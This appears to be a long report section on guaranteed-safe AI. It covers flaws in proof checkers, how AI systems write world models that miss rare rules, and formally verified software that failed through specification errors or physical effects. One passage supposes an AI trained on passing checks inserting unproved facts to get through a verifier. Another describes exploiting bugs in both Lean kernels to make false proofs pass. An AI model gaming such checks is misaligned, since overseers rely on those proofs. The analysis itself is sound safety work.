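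An AI can also prove a formal statement correctly and still leave the intended problem unsolved. In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is to determine when every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain given numbers. The formal version allowed the zeroth power of each number, which is always 1, and these extra 1s made the problem much easier. Erdős and three coauthors had posed a harder version in 1996 that excludes zeroth powers, and Aristotle's proof did not settle it.

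A fixed public statement makes such confusion easier to spot. The official text of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, lists the acceptable answers as separate lettered statements, and OpenAI matched its proof to two of them. Even so, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that the published material made a narrower claim than the original announcement.

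### Faults in the checker itself

Kernels have bugs too, and AI has become good at finding them. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaw let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect proofs checked with Comparator.

A more serious flaw came to light days later. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The kernel accepted the disproof because it mishandled certain nested definitions. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix one hour after they received a simplified example of the bug.

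This flaw was exploitable even through Comparator. The second kernel, nanoda, did not share it, but according to Lean's release notes, nanoda had an unrelated bug at about the same time, and Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both. Two kernels protect very well against accidents, since an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger a different flaw in each, but less well against an adversary who can study both and combine the exploits. This is a reason for GS AI to add independent kernels and keep attacking them, rather than treat any one kernel as infallible.

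Added axioms can also let false statements pass the checker. Van Doorn's project used an axiom that asserts any statement, which was harmless because the aim was to state a theorem and skip the proofs. In a project that claims to prove something, the same axiom would make everything provable.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the software security company Trail of Bits, describes a subtler case. Lean's logical definition of a text-slicing function returned an empty string for an extremely large position, while the compiled code for the same function returned the whole string. These results contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, so a few lines appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, with Lean's usual blue checkmarks beside them. The proof relied on an extra axiom that assumes the compiler is correct, so the kernel was not at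 fault. A command that lists a theorem's axioms revealed the extra one. Comparator's list of permitted axioms is meant to exclude such axioms.

A proof assistant can also display a theorem misleadingly. Robert Pollack pointed out in the 1990s that anyone who believes a machine-checked proof must also believe that the statement on the screen is the one the kernel checked. Freek Wiedijk later showed that many proof assistants could print one theorem so that it looked like another, and Mark Adams designed the proof assistant HOL Zero to avoid this. During the Fermat run, one file failed to compile because two unrelated objects in Mathlib share the name Gamma. Lean reported the ambiguity, but a person skimming the file might have taken Gamma to mean the wrong object.

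All of these faults have a clear remedy, because a formal standard defines what the checker should have done. Developers can fix the code, write another kernel or prove the kernel itself correct. A specification that permits cutting off a hospital can't be checked against such a standard, so somebody has to notice that it omits the hospital before anyone can fix it.

### Why mathematics is the easy case

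Mathematics mostly relies on a few old, heavily used definitions. Thousands of people have used the definition of a group to prove theorems, and many of those theorems would fail if Mathlib's version were wrong. One exception is a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, which relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. But specialists broadly agree on what those lines should say.

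Mathematical definitions do not have to match anything in the outside world. Anything that satisfies the definition of a group is a group, but the equations that describe a power station can be wrong about how it behaves. Software lies somewhere in between, because people write its rules, but verified programs have still failed because of effects their models left out.

A world model for an electricity grid would have few of these advantages. Many of its definitions would be new and specific to that grid, and they would change whenever somebody connected new equipment. No large community would have spent decades proving theorems about them. The people affected might also disagree about which outcomes are acceptable, and five experts could not settle that disagreement the way the Yang–Mills committee settled its question.

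Mathematicians can also often write the theorem statement themselves instead of leaving it to the AI. *Comparator* starts from a challenge file that the user trusts, and humans write every problem statement in *Lean Eval*, a benchmark built on it. By contrast, an AI that drafts a specification is also writing the challenge file. People could write the top-level statement themselves, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem, but a statement such as "the controller keeps the grid in its band" would depend on thousands of lines about power stations, weather and households. *Lean Eval*'s automated tests check that its statements still compile under two versions of Lean and its libraries, but do not compare what the statements mean in each. In a world model that many agents edit, revising one definition could change the meaning of every theorem that depends on it, even if the text of those theorems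 stays the same.

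## How AI systems write world models, and how those models fail on new situations

A proof checker doesn't test whether the world model matches the world, so the match depends on how the model was produced. AI can contribute in four main ways: a language model can write a simulator as code, a network can sample many candidate theories, a network can serve as the simulator itself, or an AI can derive a simplified model from known physics. Each method can fail in situations that the data or instructions did not cover.

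### Writing the simulator as code

A language model receives a description of a system, often with some records of its behavior, and writes a program that computes the next state from the current state and an action. *Code World Model* (2026) describes an early example, WorldCoder, as an agent that writes a Python program and refines it by interacting with its environment. If the program predicts that a door will open but the door stays shut, the agent can rewrite the rule for doors.

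Later systems start from other inputs. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Lehrach and colleagues turned written game rules into Python simulators that a planning program could search. Other systems produce probabilistic programs. In each case, the language model writes the program once, and an ordinary computer then runs it.

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, measured the benefit of writing world models as code. A user lists the state variables and actions and states the rules in plain language, and a language model writes the program. Their software accepts the program if it has the right form and runs without breaking stated conditions, such as a queue never having a negative length. A second model can also critique the program. In three toy worlds, the accepted programs reproduced all 24 test runs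 of 20 steps exactly, while a language model that predicted each next state directly completed none of them without error. A small network trained on 10,000 examples got every question wrong when the values lay far outside its training data, and the code got them all right.

But the user had supplied the rules. The checks cannot establish whether a program follows those rules, let alone whether the rules are right. When a weak model with 3 billion parameters wrote the code, the software accepted every program, but none was correct in every branch.

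Language models are better at writing code that runs than at deciding what belongs in a world model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* had five language models turn nine simple games into formal models, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical check, but only 28 matched the human-written reference. Those that didn't match usually had extra structure. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bid amounts that the instructions excluded, and its formal model grew to 101 states.

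In open-ended scenarios, four of the five language models mostly made the opposite mistake of leaving out things the researchers expected. Two of them received the same description of a robot arranging seats for a dinner in Riyadh, but one wrote a world model with five possible endings and the other wrote one with two.

These figures probably overstate the errors, because a situation can have several reasonable models and the scoring penalizes differences in level of detail. Omissions are the more serious fault for safety, though, because a proof cannot cover an ending that the model leaves out.

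### Sampling many theories

A single program hides how uncertain its author was, whereas a weighted set of candidate theories reveals it. Each theory *T* has a prior, which is its weight before anyone looks at the data *D*, and Bayes' rule updates that weight:

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *T*) × P(*T*)

A theory gains weight if it made the observed data likely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest generating candidate theories with a generative flow network, which builds each theory piece by piece, for example by adding one cause-and-effect link at a time. Training adjusts the network until its chance of producing a theory is proportional to that theory's updated weight, so well-supported theories appear more often than doubtful ones. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, would reason over theories in this way.

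The paper also suggests sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of candidate programs and reweights them as new data arrive. To make the theories easier to inspect, the network could favor those that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error.

Home solar panels might all disconnect when the grid's frequency dips. If the records contain no deep dip, a theory in which the panels disconnect fits the records exactly as well as one in which they stay connected, so the two theories' relative weights stay where the prior set them. A developer who kept only the best theory might drop the disconnections altogether, while sampling theories keeps them at low weight.

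Even a theory with low weight can make a controller too risky to accept. Suppose the disconnection theory has a weight of 1 in 1,000 and, if it is true, a blackout is certain under some controller. The risk is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit in the toy specification, so a verifier should reject the controller. But 1,000 independent samples have about a 37 percent chance of missing the theory entirely. An imperfectly trained network might produce it less often than its weight warrants, and if the network's building blocks cannot express it, no amount of sampling will produce it.

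### Training a network as the simulator

Developers can also skip the written theory and train a network on long records of states and actions to predict what comes next. The trained network is the world model. This approach works for video and other data that nobody knows how to describe in symbols, but it reaches only level 1 on the scale for world models.

Such a network may also predict well only while conditions stay the same. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from working out what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions. On a power grid, operators call up reserve power when the frequency falls, so the records link heavy use of reserves to low frequency. A network that learned only this correlation might predict that using fewer reserves goes with a healthier grid. Its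 forecasts could be good while the same operators were in charge, but dangerous once a new controller began to cut the reserves.

### Deriving a model from physics

The most ambitious method starts from a detailed model based on trusted physical laws. An AI or a person proposes a model with a simpler set of states, small enough for a verifier to handle, and proves that everything the detailed model can do has a counterpart in the simpler one. This makes the simpler model a sound abstraction of the detailed one.

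Grid frequency shows how much detail a good abstraction can remove. Engineers often treat all the spinning machines on a grid as one:

rate of change of frequency = *f*₀ × ΔP / (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f*₀ is the target frequency, ΔP is the gap between generation and demand, and *S* is the total capacity of the machines. *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply that capacity. With *H* at 5 seconds, a shortfall of 1 percent of capacity lowers the frequency by 0.05 hertz each second, so it reaches 49.5 hertz after ten seconds if nothing responds. With *H* at 2 seconds, it reaches 49.5 hertz after four seconds.

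Dalrymple and colleagues expect such derivations to require an immense amount of computation and suggest building them in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. The specification would also have to keep the system within conditions where the physical theories are known to be accurate.

Physical laws also don't determine settings that people choose, such as the frequency at which a solar panel's electronics disconnect, which a manufacturer or regulator sets. A derivation therefore has to begin from a list of the equipment and its settings. If an AI compiled that list, anything it omitted would be missing from every later proof.

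### Accurate predictions from the wrong laws

The natural way to judge a world model is to compare its predictions with what happens. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts accurately has also learned the mechanism behind the data.

One study trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems whose planets moved under Newton's laws. The 109-million-parameter model predicted planets' positions in systems it had not seen with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

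The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, giving it 1 percent of the correct forces for our solar system as examples. Its predictions were badly wrong, though a network that already used Newton's mechanics should have needed little more than those examples. Next they trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's formula depends on both masses and the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, and one of them, cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

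Networks trained on the board game Othello suggest how this can happen. When the team trained one to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the list of legal moves right. It seemed to have kept little beyond what it needed to predict the next move. A network trained only to predict grid frequency might likewise keep no information about an overheating cable that has not yet affected the frequency.

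The training setup caused part of the failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated labels and had to learn which labels stood for neighboring values. They instead used continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see.

When the network was given only the two latest positions, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it was given 100 positions, its activity instead encoded the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse, much as Kepler had described orbits before Newton explained them.

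The ellipse version predicted better, so a developer choosing between the two on prediction error would have picked the one without forces. That choice works for planets, but a spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its ellipse, and predicting its new path requires a model of forces. A controller is more like the spacecraft, because its purpose is to change what happens.

### When the AI writes down the law

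A written law is easier to inspect than a network, but as with a network, a good fit is weak evidence that it is correct. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models in 22 simulated worlds with altered physics, including hidden particles and forces that change over time. Each model chose its own experiments, then submitted the law as a Python program and explained it in words. A model passed only if its program had a small prediction error and its explanation was nearly complete.

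Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26 percent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error but passed only 22 percent and 36 percent on the same two measures. When the researchers allowed GPT-5.5 more rounds of experiments, its error kept falling, but its explanations stopped improving after the fourth round. They interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

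*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of fourteen language models on 118 problems from current research. In one part, the models proposed formulas for real data, and the researchers scored each formula separately for fit and for scientific validity, such as respecting known physical limits. When two formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more valid in 53.6 percent of comparisons, counting ties in validity as half, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

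In the other part, the team altered published laws, usually by adding a term, and let the models query a simulator that followed the altered version. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42 percent of the tasks, more than any other model. All fourteen models found the textbook form of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, but none found what the team had added. A drafting AI with this weakness would get the standard frequency equation right but miss anything specific to one country's grid.

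GPT-6 scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.5 on recovering the hidden laws, but only 1 point higher on scientific validity.

A reviewer also needs to see the evidence for a proposed law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) gave credit only if a report described the altered laws correctly and supported them with evidence from the model's own exploration. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7 percent of cases and ten other models in none. Claude Opus 5 also described the laws correctly 16.7 percent of the time, but without adequate evidence. If it were drafting a world model, reviewers could not tell its correct laws from its wrong ones by reading its reports.

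### Rules that the tests never trigger

A world model can pass every test and still be wrong if the tests never reach the faulty part. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives an example from a small chess-like game. If both generals are alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided only 2.5 percent of games between random players, but about half the games between competent ones.

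A simulator without the rule can match every move in a sample of random games. A planning program using such a simulator won 40.4 percent of 2,400 games against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with 49.5 percent when both sides had the correct rules. Yet the faulty simulator was right about at least 98 percent of the positions the planner considered.

The result also held when a language model wrote the simulator. In twenty runs, GPT-5.4-mini received the rules without the tiebreak. Nine of its simulators passed the test, all in runs where the sampled games happened not to include the tiebreak. With those nine, the planner won only 34.5 percent of its games.

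If a rule comes into play in a fraction *r* of cases, the chance that *N* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For this game and 40 test games, that is about 36 percent. Aguilar Martín estimates the expected harm by multiplying this chance by the harm that lacking the rule would cause. Rules that often matter are usually easy to catch. In Connect Four, every rule he tried that strongly affected play came up in at least 12 percent of random games. Random tests are more likely to miss a rule that applies in situations that skilled play reaches but random play seldom does.

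A power grid event that happens once in ten years on average has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from ten years of records. If it is absent, nothing in the data favors a model that includes the event over one that omits it. Any AI drafting the model, however capable, would then have to get the rule for the event from another source, such as an equipment manual.

Neither the smaller nor the larger version of GPT-5.4 wrote the missing rule into its simulator, even when Aguilar Martín supplied 54 real examples of it and allowed twelve rounds of correction. When given the rule in words, the smaller version coded it correctly on the first attempt. The test covered only one model family and one game, and GPT-6's results on hidden laws suggest that newer models are better at inferring rules. Still, the result is a good reason to give an AI drafting a world model the manuals and engineering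 standards as well as the measurements.

### How small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound on modeling error follows from a short argument. Suppose that at each step the model is right with probability at least 1 − ε, given that it was right at every earlier step. The probability that it is right at all *n* steps is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If it is right at all of them, the real system has done only what the model allows, so whatever a proof established about the model also holds in reality.

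If ε is 0.0001, the bound guarantees a probability of about 90 percent over 1,000 steps and about 37 percent over 10,000 steps, which take less than three hours at one step per second.

The bound can be too pessimistic because it counts harmless errors, such as a forecast that is off by a thousandth of a hertz. A model that returns a range of outcomes is wrong only when the actual outcome falls outside it, so engineers can lower ε by having the model predict wider ranges.

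It can also be too optimistic, because ε has to hold at every step given that nothing has gone wrong before. If developers know only the overall chance of error at each step, and not how the errors are related, they can guarantee only a 1 − *n*ε chance of no errors. This is 90 percent for 1,000 steps and zero for 10,000.

ε is especially hard to interpret when the world model is written as code. A language model that predicts each state directly makes scattered mistakes, and in one of Schwoebel and colleagues' toy worlds it first went wrong after 2.3 steps on average. A program with a missing rule is wrong only when that rule applies, but it is wrong every time, so its average error rate depends almost entirely on how often the controller brings about those situations.

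### Why searching for a plan finds the model's errors

A system searching for an acceptable plan keeps the plans that the model predicts are acceptable, whereas developers measure the model's accuracy on cases they selected without regard to its predictions.

If only 10 of 1,000 candidate plans are safe, a world model that approves all 10 and wrongly approves 1 percent of the unsafe plans judges about 99 percent of the plans correctly. But about half of the roughly 20 plans it approves are unsafe. For only 1 in 10,000 approved plans to be unsafe, the model could wrongly approve only about one in a million unsafe plans.

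A proof does not change these numbers, because the mistake is in the model. Searching harder makes things worse if safe plans are rare. If only 1 of 1,000 plans is safe, about 10 of the 11 approved plans would be unsafe.

On the toy grid, there are 1,000 candidate controllers, and the specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Suppose home solar panels now disconnect at 49.7 hertz and the world model has no term for this. The verifier correctly rejects 980 controllers that would leave the band for other reasons. Ten more are safe because they hold enough power in reserve to keep the frequency close to 50 hertz. The last ten save money by holding less and letting the frequency dip to 49.6 hertz about once an hour. In the model, such a dip does no harm, so the verifier approves these controllers too. In reality, the first dip disconnects the panels, which deepens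 the shortfall and could black out the grid.

If the operator picked one of the 20 at random, the chance of a blackout would be one in two. But an operator would more likely pick the cheapest, which are the ones that dip. Training rejected controllers on counterexamples, as in the gatekeeper workflow, would also steer them toward whatever passes the model's check.

The model might have looked excellent in testing. Suppose past operators let the frequency fall below 49.7 hertz for only one second in a million, all before the panels were installed. If the model would now get only those seconds wrong, its average error is one in a million, which would seem to support 92 percent confidence over a day. But it will probably be wrong within hours under the cheap controller.

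This suggests testing a world model on the situations that the chosen controller would create. Aguilar Martín shows how much that can help, using a second game built for the purpose. A faulty model passed all 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games, but the planner that used it then lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with a competent player's game exposed the fault.

He could run that check because he had the game's true rules to compare against. Grid engineers have no equivalent rules for how the panels respond when the frequency dips to 49.6 hertz. To find out, they would have to test the panels in a laboratory, learn how the manufacturers set them, or let the frequency fall and observe the result.

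## Formally verified systems that failed through effects their models left out

Guaranteed-safe AI has almost no track record, but engineers have spent decades proving properties of working software, and some of that software later failed. In most cases the proof was valid, but the specification was wrong, the model left out a physical or environmental effect, or unverified code around the proved part failed. In others, a faulty tool reported success without a proof. People wrote almost all of these models and specifications, so the failures give a baseline for what to expect when an AI writes them.

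### Thirteen flaws in two cryptographic libraries

The company Cryspen develops libcrux and hpke-rs, two encryption libraries that other software, including the messaging app Signal, relies on. Its developers write libcrux in the programming language Rust and use a tool called hax to translate the parts they want to verify into F*, a language for proofs. The specifications in F* restate published cryptographic standards as formulas. A completed proof shows that the code and the formula give the same result for every input.

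*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that this process missed. Nine were in code that no proof covered, and the other four were in the specifications and proofs themselves.

In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported the first of the nine, in which the same starting value produced different keys and signatures on two computers. According to *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), published by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, one of the computers lacked a processor instruction used in hashing, and the substitute code passed the wrong arguments. In another case, the verified decryption routine correctly returned an error for a corrupted message, but the unverified code that called it crashed the program. The file already contained the correct error handling, but a developer had disabled it.

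In released versions of hpke-rs, the counter that numbers encrypted messages restarted at zero after about 4.3 billion, reusing values that must never repeat. The library also omitted a check that its standard requires on the result of a key exchange. Of two milder flaws in libcrux, one let it accept a second version of a valid signature, and the other removed five bits of randomness from new keys.

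Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports two more errors in how libcrux checks signatures made with ML-DSA, a standard designed to resist quantum computers. One check compared a number with a limit about twice as high as the correct one, so no signature could fail it. The other used the previous count in a list instead of the current one. The ninth flaw, a byte-order error, caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum protocol.

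The four flaws inside the boundary are more relevant to GS AI. Two were wrong formulas in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys. A program rounds a division to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor before dividing. One formula added 1,664, which is right for the formula above it but not for its own divisor. With one setting, it turned an input of 0 into 832. The other formula added two polynomials in different representations, so the sum was meaningless.

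The running code was correct in both cases, as Symbolic Software points out in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* ("CE Labs" is its name for Cryspen). Both errors had been in the specification since its first version in August 2024. They survived because the build system accepted the proofs linking code to formulas without checking them. An attempt to finish those proofs should have failed and exposed the errors, because nobody can prove that correct code computes a different function. Symbolic Software's argument that completed proofs would have certified the code against the wrong mathematics therefore seems mistaken.

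The third flaw was a lemma asserting that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit into a single bit. A developer had apparently copied the limit from a neighboring lemma, where it was correct. The build system skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated script that turned them back on. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as verified, even though no checker had ever accepted a proof of the false lemma.

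In the fourth case, the specification of a multiplication multiplied the first number by itself and ignored the second. A setting hid this definition from the automated prover, which relied instead on unproved axioms describing ordinary multiplication. The axioms correctly described the processor but contradicted the definition. A proof that used only the axioms might therefore have reached the right conclusion, but anyone who revealed the definition to the prover could have derived a contradiction and used it to prove any statement. This flaw did not affect the running code either.

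Cryspen replied after the first reports and before the publication of these four. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, and accepted personal blame for the faulty substitute code. Bhargavan argued that bugs in verified libraries tend to be in wrappers and platform-specific code. The older library HACL* has 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of supporting C code from the compiler, and most of the bugs users have found were in the supporting code. Its developers have had to correct the specifications twice in nine years.

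Cryspen began revising its documentation to describe more precisely what the proofs cover, and in March 2026 it fixed the two signature checks. According to *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that strongly favors Kobeissi, Bhargavan later conceded that "we did not do great with these advisories".

Kobeissi is not neutral, since Symbolic Software has released a competitor to hpke-rs, but the published code clearly shows the errors. Bhargavan's account fits the nine flaws in unverified code well. The claim about verified code did not last, although none of the four flaws inside the verification boundary changed what the deployed software did. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but Amazon managed them better by documenting what its proofs cover and running the proofs automatically when the code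 changes.

### Where verified code meets everything else

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in an earlier study of different software, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They found 16 bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers. The proofs for IronFleet and Verdi were meant to show that the group of servers behaves like a single reliable one. Chapar's proofs covered a weaker property, that nobody sees an effect before its cause.

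"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" classed eleven of the bugs it reported as bugs in the shim layer, the thin layer that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. The proofs for Chapar, one of the systems studied, assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its shim layer used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data, so a user might see the reply to a request without seeing the request. Chapar's developers responded that the guarantee holds if the stated assumptions about communication hold. That is correct, but the program they built did not meet those assumptions.

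Verdi had a similar problem with disks. When its shim layer saved a new snapshot of the data, it discarded the old one before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment would lose the data.

One of the eleven bugs occurred in code generated from the proof itself. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of stack memory, the space a program uses to keep track of its unfinished steps. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory it would need.

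IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request only once. The servers did so anyway, but when the researchers disabled this safeguard by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The researchers counted the omission as a specification error, but IronFleet's developers did not consider it a bug, because the property they had set out to prove, as they understood it, allowed repeated requests. The second specification error was in a Chapar test program, which checked a condition that was always true at that point.

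The remaining three bugs were in verification tools. IronFleet's developers had packaged the prover with incompatible files, so it crashed every time. The build tool read only the verifier's first message and missed the second, which reported the crash. It therefore reported success for any program, even one that asserted something plainly false.

Translation tools can fail more subtly. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five programs that have security gaps even though they compile, pass their functional tests and go through hax without a warning. In some, the F* version behaves differently from the Rust code, so a valid proof about the F* version might not hold for the Rust code. Others use hax features that let an author insert unproved facts. These features would be particularly risky if an AI system wrote the proofs and had been rewarded in training for passing the check.

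The breakdown below combines the two bug counts. It lists the memory crash as an omitted physical effect, though Fonseca and colleagues list it with the shim bugs.

| Kind of failure | libcrux and hpke-rs | IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | 3 | 2 |
| Unverified code or interface | 9 | 10 |
| Omitted physical or environmental effect | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty tool or skipped check | 1 | 3 |

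Nineteen of the 29 flaws were in code outside the proofs. The low number of physical effects may partly reflect the scope of the studies, since Fonseca and colleagues excluded hardware and operating-system faults, and Kobeissi studied software. The categories also overlap. For example, Chapar's message problem was an error in unverified code, but it arose because a real network does something that the model rules out.

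### Physical effects outside the model

The best-known example involves seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4's developers proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code do what the specification requires, and that it can be configured to stop programs in separate compartments from interfering with each other. The correctness proof took about 480,000 lines and 11 person-years.

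The seL4 developers publish a list of what the proofs assume, including that the hardware works as documented and that the code that starts the machine is correct. The proof about separate compartments also leaves out time. Two programs on one processor share its caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data, so one program can learn something about the other by timing its own memory accesses.

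In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in common processors that let a program use timing differences to read memory it wasn't allowed to access. The developers of seL4 and other operating systems had to add defenses. The seL4 proofs remained valid because they covered which data a program could read directly, but not what it could infer from timing.

Cryptographic software has the same difficulty. Slides from Bhargavan's OpenSSL Conference talk describe an automated check that stops Rust code from branching on secret values or dividing them, since either can change how long a program takes. The check does not rule out leaks that the compiler introduces later or that arise inside the processor. But the verification work exposed KyberSlash, a timing flaw in several widely used programs. In that case, writing down the assumptions helped people notice an effect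 that others had missed.

Kernel proofs typically assume that memory changes only when a program or device writes to it, but memory chips can violate this assumption. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that reading one row of a memory chip many times in quick succession can change bits in neighboring rows. This happened in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, and other researchers soon used the effect, now called Rowhammer, to take control of ordinary computers. On a computer with vulnerable chips, one program can therefore alter another's data even if the kernel has a valid proof that no program may write to another's memory.

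A model can also leave out device behavior rather than a law of physics. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. A security proof for this exchange was published in 2005, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens disclosed KRACK, an attack on the exchange. The proof had shown that the key stays secret and that each device verifies the other's identity. Both results still held, but the model had no step in which a device installs the key and starts to use it.

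Radio messages often get lost, so routers resend them. Many devices responded to a repeated message by reinstalling the same key and resetting a counter whose values must never repeat. An attacker within radio range could trigger this and decrypt some of the traffic. The proof used a detailed model of the messages, but the failure depended on what a device does after receiving one.

### What the proofs did prevent

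The US military research agency DARPA tested how well verified software withstands attack. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Professional hackers then had six weeks at a time to break in, with full access to the source code and design documents. Fisher and colleagues report that the hackers could take over the quadcopter in flight before the programme rebuilt its software.

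By the end of the first phase, the hackers could not break into the quadcopter. It had about 80,000 lines of new high-assurance code, and the developers had proved that the software used memory safely and discarded every message that was malformed or came from an unauthorized sender.

For the second phase, the developers added an unverified camera application running on Linux and used seL4 to isolate it from the flight-critical software. This time the hackers started with full administrator control of the Linux compartment, but they still could not get out of it or disturb the flight of either aircraft. In one test, they destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was in the air, and the quadcopter kept flying normally. In the last phase, a verified component kept the helicopter inside a permitted area even after someone had planted malware during maintenance or hidden it in a camera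 module.

The results are impressive, but the rules mostly limited the hackers to the conditions that the proofs assumed. DARPA assumed the hardware was correct and excluded attacks that needed physical access. Jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter. The tests are good evidence that proofs hold when their assumptions do, but they could not reveal a hardware effect that the proofs left out, such as Meltdown, which became public only after the tests.

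Bug hunts outside the programme have also found few flaws in proved code. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months examining the three verified systems they studied, and found no mistakes in the protocols the servers use to agree. Bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs in one year, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Still, the proofs covered the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right.

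CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave like the originals, did similarly well. A team including John Regehr tested eleven C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which had no proof at the time, and in its model of the hardware. About six years of computer time spent on testing found no errors in the proved middle part, where every other compiler had some. The hardware error is the closest of these cases to a wrong world model in GS AI, because CompCert's developers had proved the output correct for a processor that differed slightly from the real one.

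Fonseca and colleagues attribute the rarity of bugs in proved code to redundancy. A bad program passes verification only if developers make one mistake in the program and a matching one in the specification or the verifier. If 1 function in 100 has an error in its code and, independently, 1 in 100 has an error in its specification, only 1 in 10,000 would have both, and the two errors would still have to match for the function to pass. The errors in the ML-KEM formulas, for example, did not match the code, so a completed check should have caught them.

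### What carries over when AI writes the models

AI can now prove properties of much more of a system, including the parts where most of these flaws occurred. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved key security properties of the machine code of Signal's main software library. Machine code is the instructions that the processor runs, so a faulty compiler cannot undermine the result. AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 trusted lines containing the specifications and a description of the processor.

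Verified Garbage (2026), a cryptography library written entirely by language models, is verified more broadly. It includes models of the instruction sets of six processor families and proofs that its running time does not depend on secrets. Under this approach, much of the platform-specific code that caused trouble in libcrux would have a proof. But a model of what each instruction computes may still omit how the chip executes it, which is where Spectre and Rowhammer arise. In that case, the proofs cover all of the software but leave out the same physical effects as seL4's.

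Revision should also become faster. When developers discover an omission, they have to change the model and repair every proof that depended on the old version. The proof of one small kernel took 11 person-years, so people could rarely do this for anything large, but agents that write millions of lines of proof may be able to redo the work in days. Agents would also make it easier to keep every proof up to date. The wrong rounding formula in libcrux remained for about eighteen months, even though a routine check should have caught it.

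Faster revision helps only after someone has noticed the omission, and in these cases noticing it required knowledge from outside the model. Valsorda's report was based on a comparison of two computers. Kobeissi compared the specifications with the published standards. Fonseca and colleagues looked for faults they knew from other systems. AI systems can do all of this, and probably read more patiently than people. But an AI that relies only on the model and the proofs is limited to the same information as the prover.

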